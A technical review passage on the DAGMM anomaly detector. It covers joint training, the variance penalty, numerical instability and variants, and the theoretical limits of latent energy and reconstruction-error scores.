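Zong and colleagues argue against two-stage fitting because its two parts have inconsistent goals. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct may discard details that matter little for reconstruction but would help to separate dense regions from sparse ones. They also found that training the autoencoder first and then continuing with the joint objective limited detection accuracy, because a well-trained autoencoder hardly moves from the solution it has already reached. They therefore start joint training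 from random weights.

"Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection" claims that joint training further reduces reconstruction error by helping the autoencoder escape poor local optima. Adding terms to the loss cannot lower the minimum reconstruction error the network can reach, so joint training can only reduce the error if training on reconstruction alone stops above that minimum. Whether it does depends on the network and the data.

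At least one later comparison instead found a disadvantage to joint training. In *ESN-DAGMM*, Chen, Zhao and Liu (2026) adapted the method to time series from a mobile-network test bed. Each input has 13 performance indicators over 28 time steps. Their encoder is an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random internal weights and a trained output layer. Because few weights need training, it suits small data sets, and they used only 10% of their data for training. They also fitted a two-stage version with an echo state encoder, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The silhouette score in the table runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are compact and well separated.

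| Model, with 10 latent dimensions and 2 components | Mean squared reconstruction error | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Echo state encoder, two-stage fitting | 0.266 | 0.129 |
| Echo state encoder, joint training | 0.372 | 0.423 |
| Fully connected encoder, joint training | 0.517 | 0.268 |

Joint training raised the reconstruction error by 40% but produced much better separated clusters. This would be expected if the energy term pushes the codes towards a distribution that the mixture fits well. The experiment did not test anomaly detection, and anomalies may still fall inside well-separated clusters of normal data.

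### Why codes shrink without the penalty

Zong and colleagues added the third term to counter the singularity problem described earlier. Joint training creates another way for that problem to arise. The following derivation uses only the formulas above, but it is not from their paper.

Suppose the encoder multiplies all $d$ coordinates of the code by a positive constant $a$. Its last layer is linear, so multiplying the weights of that layer by $a$ is enough. The first layers of the decoder and of the estimation network can divide their weights for the code by $a$, which cancels the change. Reconstructions, error features and memberships then stay exactly as they were. In the mixture, the variances of the code coordinates are $a^2$ times as large. As in the earlier example of codes multiplied by 10, this shifts all energies equally and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. The energy of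 each input becomes

$$E_{\text{new}} = E + d \log a$$

If $a$ is less than 1, every energy falls. Shrinking the codes tenfold lowers the loss by $0.23d$ without increasing reconstruction error or improving detection. Each further tenfold shrinkage lowers the loss by the same amount, so without the penalty the loss has no lower bound. Two-stage fitting avoids this problem because it fixes the codes before fitting the mixture.

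The penalty stops the shrinking. Assume that all $K$ components have the same variance $v$ in every code coordinate. Up to a constant, the part of the loss that depends on the scale of the codes is then

$$\frac{\lambda_1 d}{2} \log v + \frac{\lambda_2 K d}{v}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$v = \frac{2\lambda_2 K}{\lambda_1} = \frac{2 \times 0.005 \times K}{0.1} = 0.1K$$

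With the four components of the KDD Cup network, the codes settle at a variance of 0.4, or a standard deviation of 0.63. The table gives the two parts of the loss at this variance, at a tenth of it and at ten times as much:

| Variance of the code | Weighted energy, relative to variance 1 | Weighted penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −0.161 | 0.500 | 0.339 |
| 0.4 | −0.046 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
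| 4 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.074 |

If the variances differ between components or coordinates, the same calculation fixes their harmonic mean at $0.1K$.

The penalty also covers the two error features, which the network cannot rescale in this way because they measure reconstruction quality. A good autoencoder makes them nearly constant on normal data, with relative distances near 0 and cosine similarities near 1. If the relative distance has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of the four components, its inverse variance is 400, which adds $0.005 \times 4 \times 400 = 8$ to the loss. Compared with a variance of 1, the tighter distribution lowers the weighted energy by only 0.3. The penalty thus works against uniformly good reconstruction. It may also favour memberships that spread each component over dissimilar inputs, since that increases the variances.

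This may explain a remark in the documentation of *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model*, an unofficial TensorFlow implementation. Its developer found that the covariances became too large to detect anomalies with $\lambda_2 = 0.005$, so the default is 0.0001. The change lowers the variance of the codes from $0.1K$ to $0.002K$, by the formula above. Rescaling the codes cannot by itself improve the ranking, so any benefit more likely comes from the error features or the memberships.

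*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), by contrast, found nearly the same performance with different numbers of components and different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. We would expect this from the scaling argument if the two weights mainly set the scale of the codes. According to the TensorFlow documentation, the best $\lambda_2$ may depend on the data and on how the user normalises them, which would explain why the two reports differ.

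### Numerical failures

DAGMM users have to choose among unofficial implementations. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) notes that the original paper links to no reference code, and reports finding four attempts to replicate the results, all tailored to KDD Cup.

Training often fails on other data. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2023), in *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching*, used DAGMM as a baseline on seven data sets made up mostly of categorical attributes. They report that most implementations often produced NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0) without warning. Once the loss is NaN, the next update usually makes the network's weights NaN too, which ruins the run. With the implementation used in ADBench, a large benchmark of anomaly detectors, the loss did not improve on any of their data sets, whatever hyperparameters they tried.

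Mahmood and colleagues suspect that the matrix inversion in the energy formula causes the instability. They did not isolate the cause, but the suspicion is reasonable. When a covariance matrix is nearly singular, small rounding errors in its entries cause large errors in its inverse, and the gradient passes through that inverse. *Differentiable Expectation-Maximisation and Applications to Gaussian Mixture Model Optimal Transport* (2025) computes gradients through EM fitting of a mixture, and it also associates nearly singular covariances with greater numerical instability.

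The penalty can destabilize training further once a variance $v$ is very small, because the derivative of $\lambda_2/v$ is $-\lambda_2/v^2$, which is minus five billion at $v = 10^{-6}$. One gradient that large can move the weights far from any useful solution. NaN can also arise without any inversion, because the formula for a component's mean divides zero by zero if that component's softmax output rounds to zero for every input in a batch.

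According to *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, the covariance matrices degenerate more easily on some data sets when the code has more than one dimension. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in MR Images using Multi-Contrast Information* (2021) states that they also become singular more easily in joint training than in ordinary mixture fitting. It argues that the usual safeguards work only if the feature distribution stays fixed while the mixture is fitted, whereas in joint training every encoder update changes it.

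Mahmood and colleagues eventually obtained usable runs by modifying a public implementation in the PyTorch library. They made several changes:

- They added layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer for each input so that they stay in a moderate range, and set the initial weights explicitly.
- They stored the mixture's parameters in double precision, which carries about 16 significant digits instead of 7.
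- They kept the version of the network with the best loss on held-out normal data, and restarted any run that produced NaN before the first pass through the data was complete.
- They tuned the network by hand for each data set. For a set of bank records, for example, they cut the three hidden layers of the encoder from 1,024, 512 and 256 units to 64, 32 and 16. For two sets of network intrusions they used a configuration from the original paper, with a one-dimensional code and four components, because most others were unstable.

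Such tuning complicates comparisons with other methods. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to give all the deep models a similar number of weights, but DAGMM often became unstable at that size. A low benchmark score for DAGMM may therefore be partly due to using a network chosen because it trained stably.

The TensorFlow implementation avoids explicitly inverting each covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by using its Cholesky decomposition, $\Sigma = LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the vector $u$ that solves $Lu = z - \mu$, which takes one simple substitution per coordinate. The log-determinant $\log|\Sigma|$ is twice the sum of the logarithms of $L$'s diagonal entries. The decomposition fails if $\Sigma$ is singular, so the program first adds $10^{-6}$ to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$.

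The paper on MR images instead sets a lower bound on each covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along the component's own axes. The program decomposes each matrix, raises any eigenvalue below $10^{-6}$ to that value, and rebuilds the matrix. This guards against nearly singular matrices that DAGMM's penalty can miss because it depends only on the diagonal entries. For example, if two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9999, both diagonal entries are 1, but the smaller eigenvalue is 0.0001 and the matrix is close to singular. DAGMM's two error features may well behave like this. If the error is small and at right angles to the input, the cosine similarity is about $1 - r^2/2$, where $r$ is the relative distance, so over a narrow range of errors one feature almost determines the other.

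However, a bound of $10^{-6}$ does little to stop the codes from shrinking, because the energy keeps falling as they shrink until their standard deviation is about 0.001. An implementation can use both the penalty and the bound, since they address different problems.

### Variants

Most variants of DAGMM change the encoder or the features that the mixture receives. Alibi Detect's *Variational Auto-Encoding Gaussian Mixture Model Outlier Detector*, part of the Seldon software mentioned earlier, replaces the autoencoder with a variational one. Its encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and the program samples from that distribution. When scoring, it can sample several codes for each input, ten in the manual's example. The detector keeps DAGMM's estimation network and cosine similarity feature, but by default it uses the mean squared error instead of the relative Euclidean distance as the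 other error feature.

The default weights for the energy and the variance penalty are also DAGMM's 0.1 and 0.005, but the weight of the reconstruction term is only $10^{-7}$. This term is a log-likelihood that by default assumes a standard deviation of 0.05 for each feature, which multiplies the squared error by 200. The squared error therefore has an effective weight of about 0.00002, compared with 1 in DAGMM, so reconstruction has almost no influence on training when the data has few features. The manual advises users to balance the weights so that no single term dominates.

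Apartsin and Aperstein also use a variational autoencoder, but they build the mixture into it as the distribution the codes should follow. They do not use DAGMM's way of computing the energy and borrow only its penalty on small variances.

Chen, Ashizawa and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Organizing Map assisted Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Intrusion Detection*, keep the autoencoder and add features from a self-organising map, a grid of units trained to place similar inputs on the same or neighbouring units. They argue that a one-dimensional code cannot preserve which inputs were close together in the original data, so they append the two grid coordinates of each input's closest unit to DAGMM's code and error features. Because training the map does not use gradients, they train it beforehand and then keep it fixed, which brings back part of the two-stage approach.

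On the NSL-KDD connection records, the map raised the average F1 over ten runs from 0.77 to 0.89 and cut the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.01. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the map was tuned by grid search on F1 while DAGMM kept its published settings. Even the worst setting in the grid, however, reached an F1 of 0.80.

The advantage did not carry over to insurance claims. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Auditing Data and Impact of Categorical Encodings* (2022) tested both methods on three sets of claims, with four ways of encoding categories as numbers. It concludes that the version with the self-organising map performs worse than DAGMM, but in its table that version has the higher AUROC in 7 of the 12 cases. All 24 values lie between 0.47 and 0.56, so neither method did much better than chance. A self-organising map alone beat the combined method in 11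 of the 12 cases, which suggests that the map's information was useful but that the mixture used it poorly.

*Correlation-aware Deep Generative Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds a second encoder that takes neighbouring inputs into account. In each batch, the model links every input to its most similar neighbours (15 of them for KDD Cup). A graph attention layer computes an average of the neighbours, using learned weights, and the model adds the result to the output of the ordinary encoder. Its F1 was higher than DAGMM's on all three data sets: 0.967 against 0.937 on KDD Cup, 0.571 against 0.498 on heart-rhythm records, and 0.824 against 0.812 on satellite data.

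These gains cannot be attributed to the graph alone, because the code for KDD Cup also has eight dimensions here instead of one, and the loss has a new penalty on the squared length of the mixture's input vector. Fan and colleagues intend this penalty to keep normal inputs close to the origin and so separate them from anomalies. By the scaling argument, shrinking all the codes uniformly leaves the ranking unchanged, so the penalty can help only if it also changes how the codes are arranged. A practical drawback of the graph is that an input's code depends on its neighbours in the batch, so the same connection can get different energies in different batches.

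Recent variants mostly deal with time series. The echo state version replaces the encoder and adds mean squared error as a third error feature. *Robust Group Anomaly Detection for Quasi-Periodic Network Time Series* (2025) describes seq2GMM, which divides a series into segments and combines a sequence autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture. The method outperformed ten others, including DAGMM, on four benchmark data sets.

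New papers still use DAGMM as a baseline, sometimes in a form that departs from its design. *FourStat* (2026) applies it to windows of five consecutive values with an eight-dimensional code. A code longer than its input imposes no bottleneck, so the autoencoder could copy the window. Because the eight coordinates depend on only five numbers, they are also likely to be strongly related, which pushes the covariance matrices towards singularity. Outperforming DAGMM in this configuration is weak evidence against the original method.

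## Theory: what each score measures and what it misses

DAGMM and its variants combine the latent code with reconstruction error on the assumption that each carries information the other lacks. This assumption holds exactly for a linear autoencoder and Gaussian data, where the energy of an input is the sum of a term that depends only on the code and a term that depends only on the reconstruction error. For curved data, the split is approximate, and both terms miss some anomalies.

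### The linear Gaussian case

Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) models normal data in two steps. It draws a code $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and maps it linearly into the $D$-dimensional input space. It then adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to every coordinate:

$$x = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon$$

The covariance of the inputs is $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. It has $d$ principal directions, which span the subspace that the codes can reach, with variances $s_1^2, \dots, s_d^2$. The other $D-d$ directions contain only noise and have variance $\sigma^2$. Measured along these directions, the coordinates of $x$ are uncorrelated, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared coordinates, each divided by its variance:

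$$(x-\mu)^\top (WW^\top + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} (x-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{s_i^2} + \frac{\|r\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the coordinate along the $i$-th principal direction, and $r$ is the part of $x-\mu$ perpendicular to the subspace. The energy of $x$ is half this distance plus a constant.

Ordinary PCA uses the $y_i$ as the code and reconstructs the input without $r$, so $\|r\|^2$ is the squared reconstruction error. A Gaussian fitted to the codes alone gives an energy of $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i y_i^2/s_i^2$ plus a constant. Latent-only energy therefore measures how unusual the input's position within the subspace is, while reconstruction error measures the input's distance from the subspace. Under this model, $y$ and $r$ are independent for normal data, so knowing one score does not help predict the other. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*,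 note that a linear variational autoencoder is equivalent to probabilistic PCA, which, unlike ordinary PCA, defines a density.

The formula also sets the relative weight of the two scores. Squared reconstruction error enters the energy with weight $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 50 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding the squared error directly to the latent-only energy gives the error a weight of 1, which is right only if $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. A mixture fitted to codes and error features together learns the weighting from the data, because its covariance matrices include the variance of the error features.

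### Curved data

Real data rarely fill a flat subspace. Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, derived a version for curved data. As the code varies, the decoder traces out a curved surface in the input space, and normal inputs are points on this surface plus noise. To score an input $x$, their program encodes it as $z$, decodes $z$ to a point on the surface, and replaces the surface near that point by its tangent plane. The density then factorises approximately as

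$$p(x) \approx p(x^{\parallel}) \, p(x^{\perp})$$

where $x^{\parallel}$ is the part of the input along the tangent plane and $x^{\perp}$ the part perpendicular to it. The factorisation assumes that the two parts are independent, which Pidhorskyi and colleagues justify by supposing that noise mostly pushes inputs straight off the surface. They also assume that the reconstruction error has almost no component along the plane. An ideal projection onto the surface would satisfy this, but ordinary autoencoder training does not enforce it.

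Taking negative logs gives the counterpart of the linear formula:

$$-\log p(x) \approx E(z) + \log|\det S| - \log p(x^{\perp})$$

$E(z)$ is the energy of the code, and reconstruction error affects only the last term. The diagonal matrix $S$ contains the singular values of the decoder's Jacobian, which are the factors by which the decoder stretches small steps in the code. A linear decoder stretches the code equally everywhere, so $\log|\det S|$ is constant and doesn't change the ranking. A curved decoder may stretch one latent coordinate ten times as much in one region as in another. For the same code density, inputs in the more stretched region are then a tenth as dense, so their energy in input space is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ higher. Latent-only energy and DAGMM both omit the $\log|\det S|$ term.

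One reason for leaving out the Jacobian term is that it is slow to compute. Pidhorskyi and colleagues took about 20 milliseconds to compute the Jacobian numerically for a single image, and the program must then decompose it. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* gives the same factorisation and also describes the calculation as computationally demanding.

### Four points

Suppose normal data form two equally large clusters in the plane. The first coordinate $x_1$ is near −3 or 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster, and the second coordinate $x_2$ is near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nearly all the variance is along $x_1$, so a linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps $x_1$ and reconstructs every input as $(x_1, 0)$. The latent-only energy comes from a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to $x_1$. The joint energy adds the signed residual $x_2$ as an independent Gaussian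 feature. The last row gives each score's threshold for flagging 1% of normal inputs.

| Input | Squared reconstruction error | Latent-only energy | Joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), centre of a cluster | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 0 | 18.2 | 16.8 |
| (10, 0), beyond the clusters | 0 | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| (3, 2), off the line | 4 | 0.9 | 199.5 |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 0.066 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

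Reconstruction error detects only (3, 2), and latent-only energy detects only the two other anomalies. Joint energy detects all three.

Joint energy also adds up small deviations. The input (4.15, 0.23) is 2.3 standard deviations from the cluster's centre in each coordinate. Its squared error is 0.053 and its latent-only energy is 3.6, so neither score alone would flag it, but its joint energy of 4.8 is above the threshold. However, joint energy is slightly less sensitive to deviations in only one coordinate. The input (3, 0.28) has a squared error of 0.078, which reconstruction error alone would flag, but its joint energy of 3.5 is below the threshold.

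The signed residual is convenient here because the reconstruction can differ from the input along only one direction. DAGMM's relative distance and cosine similarity would both be 0/0 at (0, 0), where the input and its reconstruction have zero length.

### Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs

The perfect reconstruction of (10, 0) follows from a general result, which Bouman and Heskes prove for PCA and linear autoencoders, building on work from the 1980s. Let the columns of $V_d$ be the $d$ principal directions of centred data, and write inputs as row vectors. Encoding and decoding multiply an input by $V_d V_d^\top$. Any input $a = cV_d^\top$ in the subspace is then reconstructed exactly, because $V_d^\top V_d$ is the identity:

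$$a V_d V_d^\top = c V_d^\top V_d V_d^\top = c V_d^\top = a$$

Since the vector $c$ can have any length, $a$ can be arbitrarily far from every training input while the reconstruction error stays at zero. The same proof applies to a linear autoencoder at its optimum, because it multiplies the code by some invertible matrix and the decoder undoes this. In the decomposition, the residual term is zero however large the latent term becomes.

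Most autoencoders use nonlinear units, often ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes argue that far outside the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves as a single linear map. They trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data, with hidden layers of 5, 1 and 5 units. For 100 points from one Gaussian, they found a region of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. The error there was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. Such a region may not extend forever, because the encoder and decoder need not match so far out. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed an area between them.

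Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive or negative inputs, did better. With one Gaussian, the region of good reconstruction ended near the outermost samples. With two clusters, inputs in a band between them still had lower errors than many, but not all, normal inputs. Bouman and Heskes associate the difference with smoothness, since the sigmoid lacks the ReLU's kink. Levelling off seems the more likely cause, because softplus is smooth everywhere but grows linearly for large inputs, so it should extrapolate much as a ReLU does.

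They then looked for failures on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional code. They decoded points from across the latent space into artificial images and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed these:

| Normal digits | Error of the artificial image | Lowest error of any normal image |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
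| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

The image from the autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 shared features with these digits but looked like none of them, and its code lay outside the region of the normal codes. The other image mixed features of a 0 and a 1, and its code lay where the two classes meet. Both images had lower reconstruction error than every normal image.

These images show that such failures exist, but not that they are common. The decoder produced them, so they lie on the surface it can reproduce, where low errors are most likely. Bouman and Heskes also report that the failures did not always appear, depending on the random seed and the digits chosen as normal. A region of good reconstruction could vanish after one pass through the data and return after the next. One region with low error and few training examples contained 1s drawn diagonally, which a detector should accept.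 An operator without labelled anomalies cannot tell whether a given network has such a failure. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the latent space for well-reconstructed anomalies after training.

### When reconstruction error succeeds

Yamaç and colleagues explain geometrically why reconstruction error succeeds in some cases and fails in others. They describe each group of normal inputs locally by a subspace. Suppose that in three dimensions one group lies along the first axis and another along the second. The ideal autoencoder would reproduce only the union of the two axes. The input (1, 1, 0) is at distance 1 from this union, so its error would be 1.

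A linear autoencoder cannot learn the union because its possible outputs form a subspace, and any subspace that contains both axes contains the whole plane through them. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both groups perfectly must therefore also reproduce (1, 1, 0). Yamaç and colleagues call this failure "join blindness", after the join, the smallest subspace containing all the groups. If all the anomalies lie in the join and the autoencoder projects onto it exactly, every input has zero error and AUROC is 0.5. A nonlinear network can avoid the failure, but the reconstruction loss does not penalize the failure.

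Too little capacity causes the opposite problem, "meet preference", where the network keeps the directions that all groups share and drops those specific to one group. Yamaç and colleagues prove this for linear autoencoders under simplifying assumptions, including that the groups are equally large and their specific directions are perpendicular to each other. With $M$ groups, a direction used by only one of them contributes $1/M$ of its variance to the pooled data. With ten groups, it needs more than ten times the variance of a shared direction to take priority in a narrow code. If the network drops it, normal inputs from that group get high reconstruction errors.

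The analysis has two limits. First, reconstruction error equals distance from the learned surface only if the network maps each input to the nearest point on that surface. Otherwise the error is larger than the distance, by an amount that varies between inputs. Second, subspaces extend infinitely. In the four-point example, both clusters lie on the same line, so the union of their subspaces is the whole line. A network that learned this union exactly would still reconstruct (0, 0) and (10, 0) perfectly.

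Yamaç and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and real images of the other seven digits as anomalies. The two-dimensional autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.866, so reconstruction error detected most of the real anomalies, although it could miss the artificial images. Widening the code to nine dimensions raised the AUROC to 0.893.

Their remedy adds a perturbation to a normal input during training. The loss pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input and pushes it away from the perturbed one, by a margin proportional to the size of the perturbation. This raised AUROC only to 0.897. Adding a second autoencoder, trained the same way on the first one's codes, raised it to 0.909, and further penalties and masking raised it to 0.929. The theoretical guarantee covers only inputs near the perturbations sampled during training.

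The same work found that reconstruction error can miss anomalies that are simpler than the training images. A variational autoencoder trained on sharp photographs reconstructed strongly blurred ones with about a ninth of the squared error, because blurring removes the fine detail that the model reproduces badly. Its average AUROC over seven blur tests was 0.133, far below chance. The push-and-pull loss raised an ordinary autoencoder's AUROC on these tests from 0.568 to 0.889. Some of the perturbations used in training were blurs, but the loss also helped with two distortions that training did not include, raising AUROC from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater distortion.

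### Memory modules

Other researchers changed the autoencoder so that it can no longer reconstruct arbitrary inputs. Gong, Liu and colleagues, in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, placed a memory of $N$ prototype codes $m_1, \dots, m_N$ between the encoder and the decoder. The decoder never receives the input's own code $z$. It receives a weighted average of the prototypes,

$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i$$

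where the weights come from a softmax over the cosine similarities between $z$ and each prototype. Because a mixture of many prototypes might still reproduce an anomaly, the program sets every weight below a threshold, chosen between $1/N$ and $3/N$, to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The loss also contains a small penalty on the entropy of the weights, which favours using few prototypes. Training learns the prototypes together with the network. Gong and colleagues used 100 prototypes for MNIST and 500 for small colour photographs, and found that the memory improved detection over the same autoencoder without it.

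In the four-point example, a memory with the prototypes −3 and 3 would prevent the extrapolation. The code 10 gets a weight of 0.88 for the prototype 3 and 0.12 for −3. A threshold of 0.5 removes −3, so the network reconstructs (10, 0) as (3, 0), with a squared error of 49. It also reconstructs (0.1, 0), which lies almost midway between the clusters, as (3, 0), with a squared error of 8.4.

However, the memory affects normal variation in the same way. The ordinary input (3.5, 0) now has an error of 0.25, while the input (3, 0.3), which is three standard deviations off the line, has an error of only 0.09. Yoon and colleagues say more generally that a memory limits generalisation and can leave normal inputs with large errors. Bouman and Heskes similarly report that it severely reduces reconstruction ability. More prototypes would describe the normal data more finely, but they would also provide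 more combinations that could reconstruct an anomaly.

### Normalised autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues turn reconstruction error into an energy over inputs. For an input with reconstruction error $l(x)$, their normalised autoencoder defines the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega} \exp\left(-\frac{l(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is a positive constant and $\Omega$ makes the density integrate to 1. Maximising the likelihood of normal data lowers their errors, as usual, but it also has to keep $\Omega$ small. If the network reconstructs anomalies well anywhere, the region adds to $\Omega$ and takes density away from the normal data.

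$\Omega$ takes too much computation to evaluate, so training estimates its gradient from inputs that the model generates. Each training step lowers the reconstruction errors of normal inputs and raises those of the generated inputs. The generator starts at some point and repeatedly moves towards lower error, with random noise added to each move. A well-reconstructed anomaly has a high density under the model, so the generator should reach it and training should then raise its error.

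The generator's starting point affects whether it finds regions of low reconstruction error far from the training data. A common method starts from training inputs and takes few steps, so it misses these regions. Yoon and colleagues instead search the latent space for codes that decode to inputs with low error, and start from those inputs. Bouman and Heskes later used the same kind of input to expose failures in their autoencoders.

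Yoon and colleagues trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the remaining digit as the anomaly. Averaged over the ten choices, AUROC was 0.955 for the normalised autoencoder, 0.677 for a plain autoencoder with the same architecture, and 0.423 for DAGMM. The gap between the two autoencoders was largest when the digit 1 was held out, with 0.919 for the normalised one and 0.131 for the plain one, presumably because the strokes of other digits are enough to draw a 1. The normalised autoencoder averaged only 0.679 with the common method of starting the sampling, so its gain depended almost entirely on good sampling.

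The linear case shows what normalisation changes. Yoon and colleagues derive the density of a linear normalised autoencoder with encoder $W$ and decoder $W^\top$. It is a Gaussian with inverse covariance $2(I - W^\top W)^2/T$. If the network reconstructed some direction perfectly, the corresponding entry would be zero and the density could not integrate to 1. It therefore has to shrink every reconstruction slightly. Setting $T = 2\sigma^2$ and matching the variances of the linear Gaussian model gives a squared error of

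$$l(x) = \sigma^2 \left( \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{s_i^2} + \frac{\|r\|^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

This is the full squared Mahalanobis distance times a constant, so the reconstruction error now includes the latent term. In the four-point example, where the variance along $x_1$ is 9.25, the network would reconstruct (10, 0) as about (9.67, 0), with an error of 0.108, compared with 0.010 for (3, 0). The error at (0, 0) would still be zero, because a single Gaussian cannot represent the gap. A nonlinear normalised autoencoder can represent it. In a test with eight Gaussian clusters, it gave low density to the space between them, where a plain autoencoder had low errors.

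### Inputs that share a code

A continuous encoder from $D$ numbers to fewer than $D$ must give some different inputs the same code, however it is trained, and those inputs then have the same latent density. For example, a linear encoder from 144 numbers to 32 leaves the code unchanged along at least 112 independent directions, so moving an input any distance along them does not change its latent-only energy. In the four-point example, (3, 2) and (3, 1000) have the same latent-only energy as the cluster's centre.

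Yamaç and colleagues found evidence of this in real images, using MNIST. Their first autoencoder, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, reconstructed the digit 8 poorly, but the 8's code was close to those of normal 5s. A second autoencoder, which takes only codes as input, reconstructed that code well. The digit 1 had a small reconstruction error in the image but a large one in the code. Their code score was a reconstruction error rather than an energy, but any score that depends only on the code would also have trouble detecting the 8s.

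Reconstruction error can separate inputs that share a code, as in the earlier toy example. These inputs have the same reconstruction, so at most one of them can match it exactly, and each input's error grows with its distance from that reconstruction.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even an encoder that loses no information can put anomalies in dense regions. An invertible function $f$ changes the density of a continuous variable according to

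$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it brings them together. Suppose the durations of normal network connections, in seconds, have the density $e^{-t}$. A designer could use either the duration or its logarithm as the feature:

| Duration | Energy of the duration | Energy of its logarithm |
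|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 5 seconds | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The longer connection is more anomalous when duration is measured in seconds, but the ranking reverses on the logarithmic scale. Both calculations use the true density and the same information about each connection, so a better fit or more data would not show which ranking is right.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the label "anomaly" belongs to the underlying event, so with unlimited data an invertible change of representation should not affect it. But such a change can alter the density almost arbitrarily. For any continuous score bounded below by a positive number, they construct a continuous invertible map that makes the density at every point equal that score. The map only has to stretch or compress one coordinate. They note that the same reasoning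 applies to low-dimensional features that contain only relevant information, so a well-chosen latent code does not avoid the problem.

A second result applies more directly to training an encoder towards a chosen distribution. For any two points in two or more dimensions, there is a continuous invertible map that swaps their densities without changing the overall distribution. The construction transforms a small region to a uniform distribution and rotates it so that the two points change places. An encoder's codes can therefore follow a standard Gaussian perfectly both before and after such a map swaps the energies of an anomaly and a normal input. DAGMM's joint training rewards a good fit between the codes and the mixture, but that fit does not determine which inputs receive low energies.

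Reconstruction training does not rule out such a map either, because if the encoder applies it to its codes and the decoder reverses it, every reconstruction stays the same. In practice, neural networks favour fairly smooth maps, and nothing suggests that they tend to learn the contrived ones in the proofs. Like the artificial digits of Bouman and Heskes, the proofs show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They do mean that latent energy works only when the encoder happens to arrange normal and anomalous inputs in a suitable way.

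One response, taken by Yoon and colleagues, is to define anomalies as inputs that lie entirely outside the range of normal data, since no invertible map can change whether an input lies outside that range. They regard most common image tests as examples. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this definition helps in general, because even slight Gaussian noise gives every input nonzero density. Another response is the correction factor of Pidhorskyi and colleagues, which converts latent density to the original input coordinates. The corrected density no longer depends on the encoder's arbitrary coordinates, but it still depends on how the inputs are expressed, such as whether a duration is given in seconds or as the logarithm of seconds.

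A detector can avoid this problem by dividing the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution that represents anomalies. The Jacobian factors cancel in the ratio, so the score does not depend on the choice of coordinates. However, the designer has to specify the background, which means guessing what anomalies look like. Using density alone also involves a guess, because it is equivalent to using a ratio with a uniform background in the designer's chosen coordinates.

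Reconstruction error also depends on the choice of coordinates. Recording a duration in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies its squared error by a million, so this attribute alone may determine the ranking. The ranking by Gaussian energy stays the same under such a linear change, as the earlier example of rescaled codes showed, and only nonlinear changes alter it.

### Low energy at the centre

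In high-dimensional latent spaces, the codes with the lowest energy almost never occur. For a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions, the energy is $\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$ plus a constant. This first term has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 5.7 for the codes of normal inputs, but it is 0 at the centre. Most codes lie in a thin shell about 8 units from the centre, because the shell has far more volume than the region near the centre and its density is still appreciable. An anomaly whose code is near zero would therefore score as more normal than almost any normal input.

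In $d$ dimensions, the energy at the centre is $\sqrt{d/2}$ standard deviations below the average:

| Latent dimensions | Standard deviations below average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 5.7 |

The problem therefore hardly affects the three-number vector that DAGMM uses for KDD Cup. In a mixture with wide components in a large latent space, it occurs at the centre of every component.

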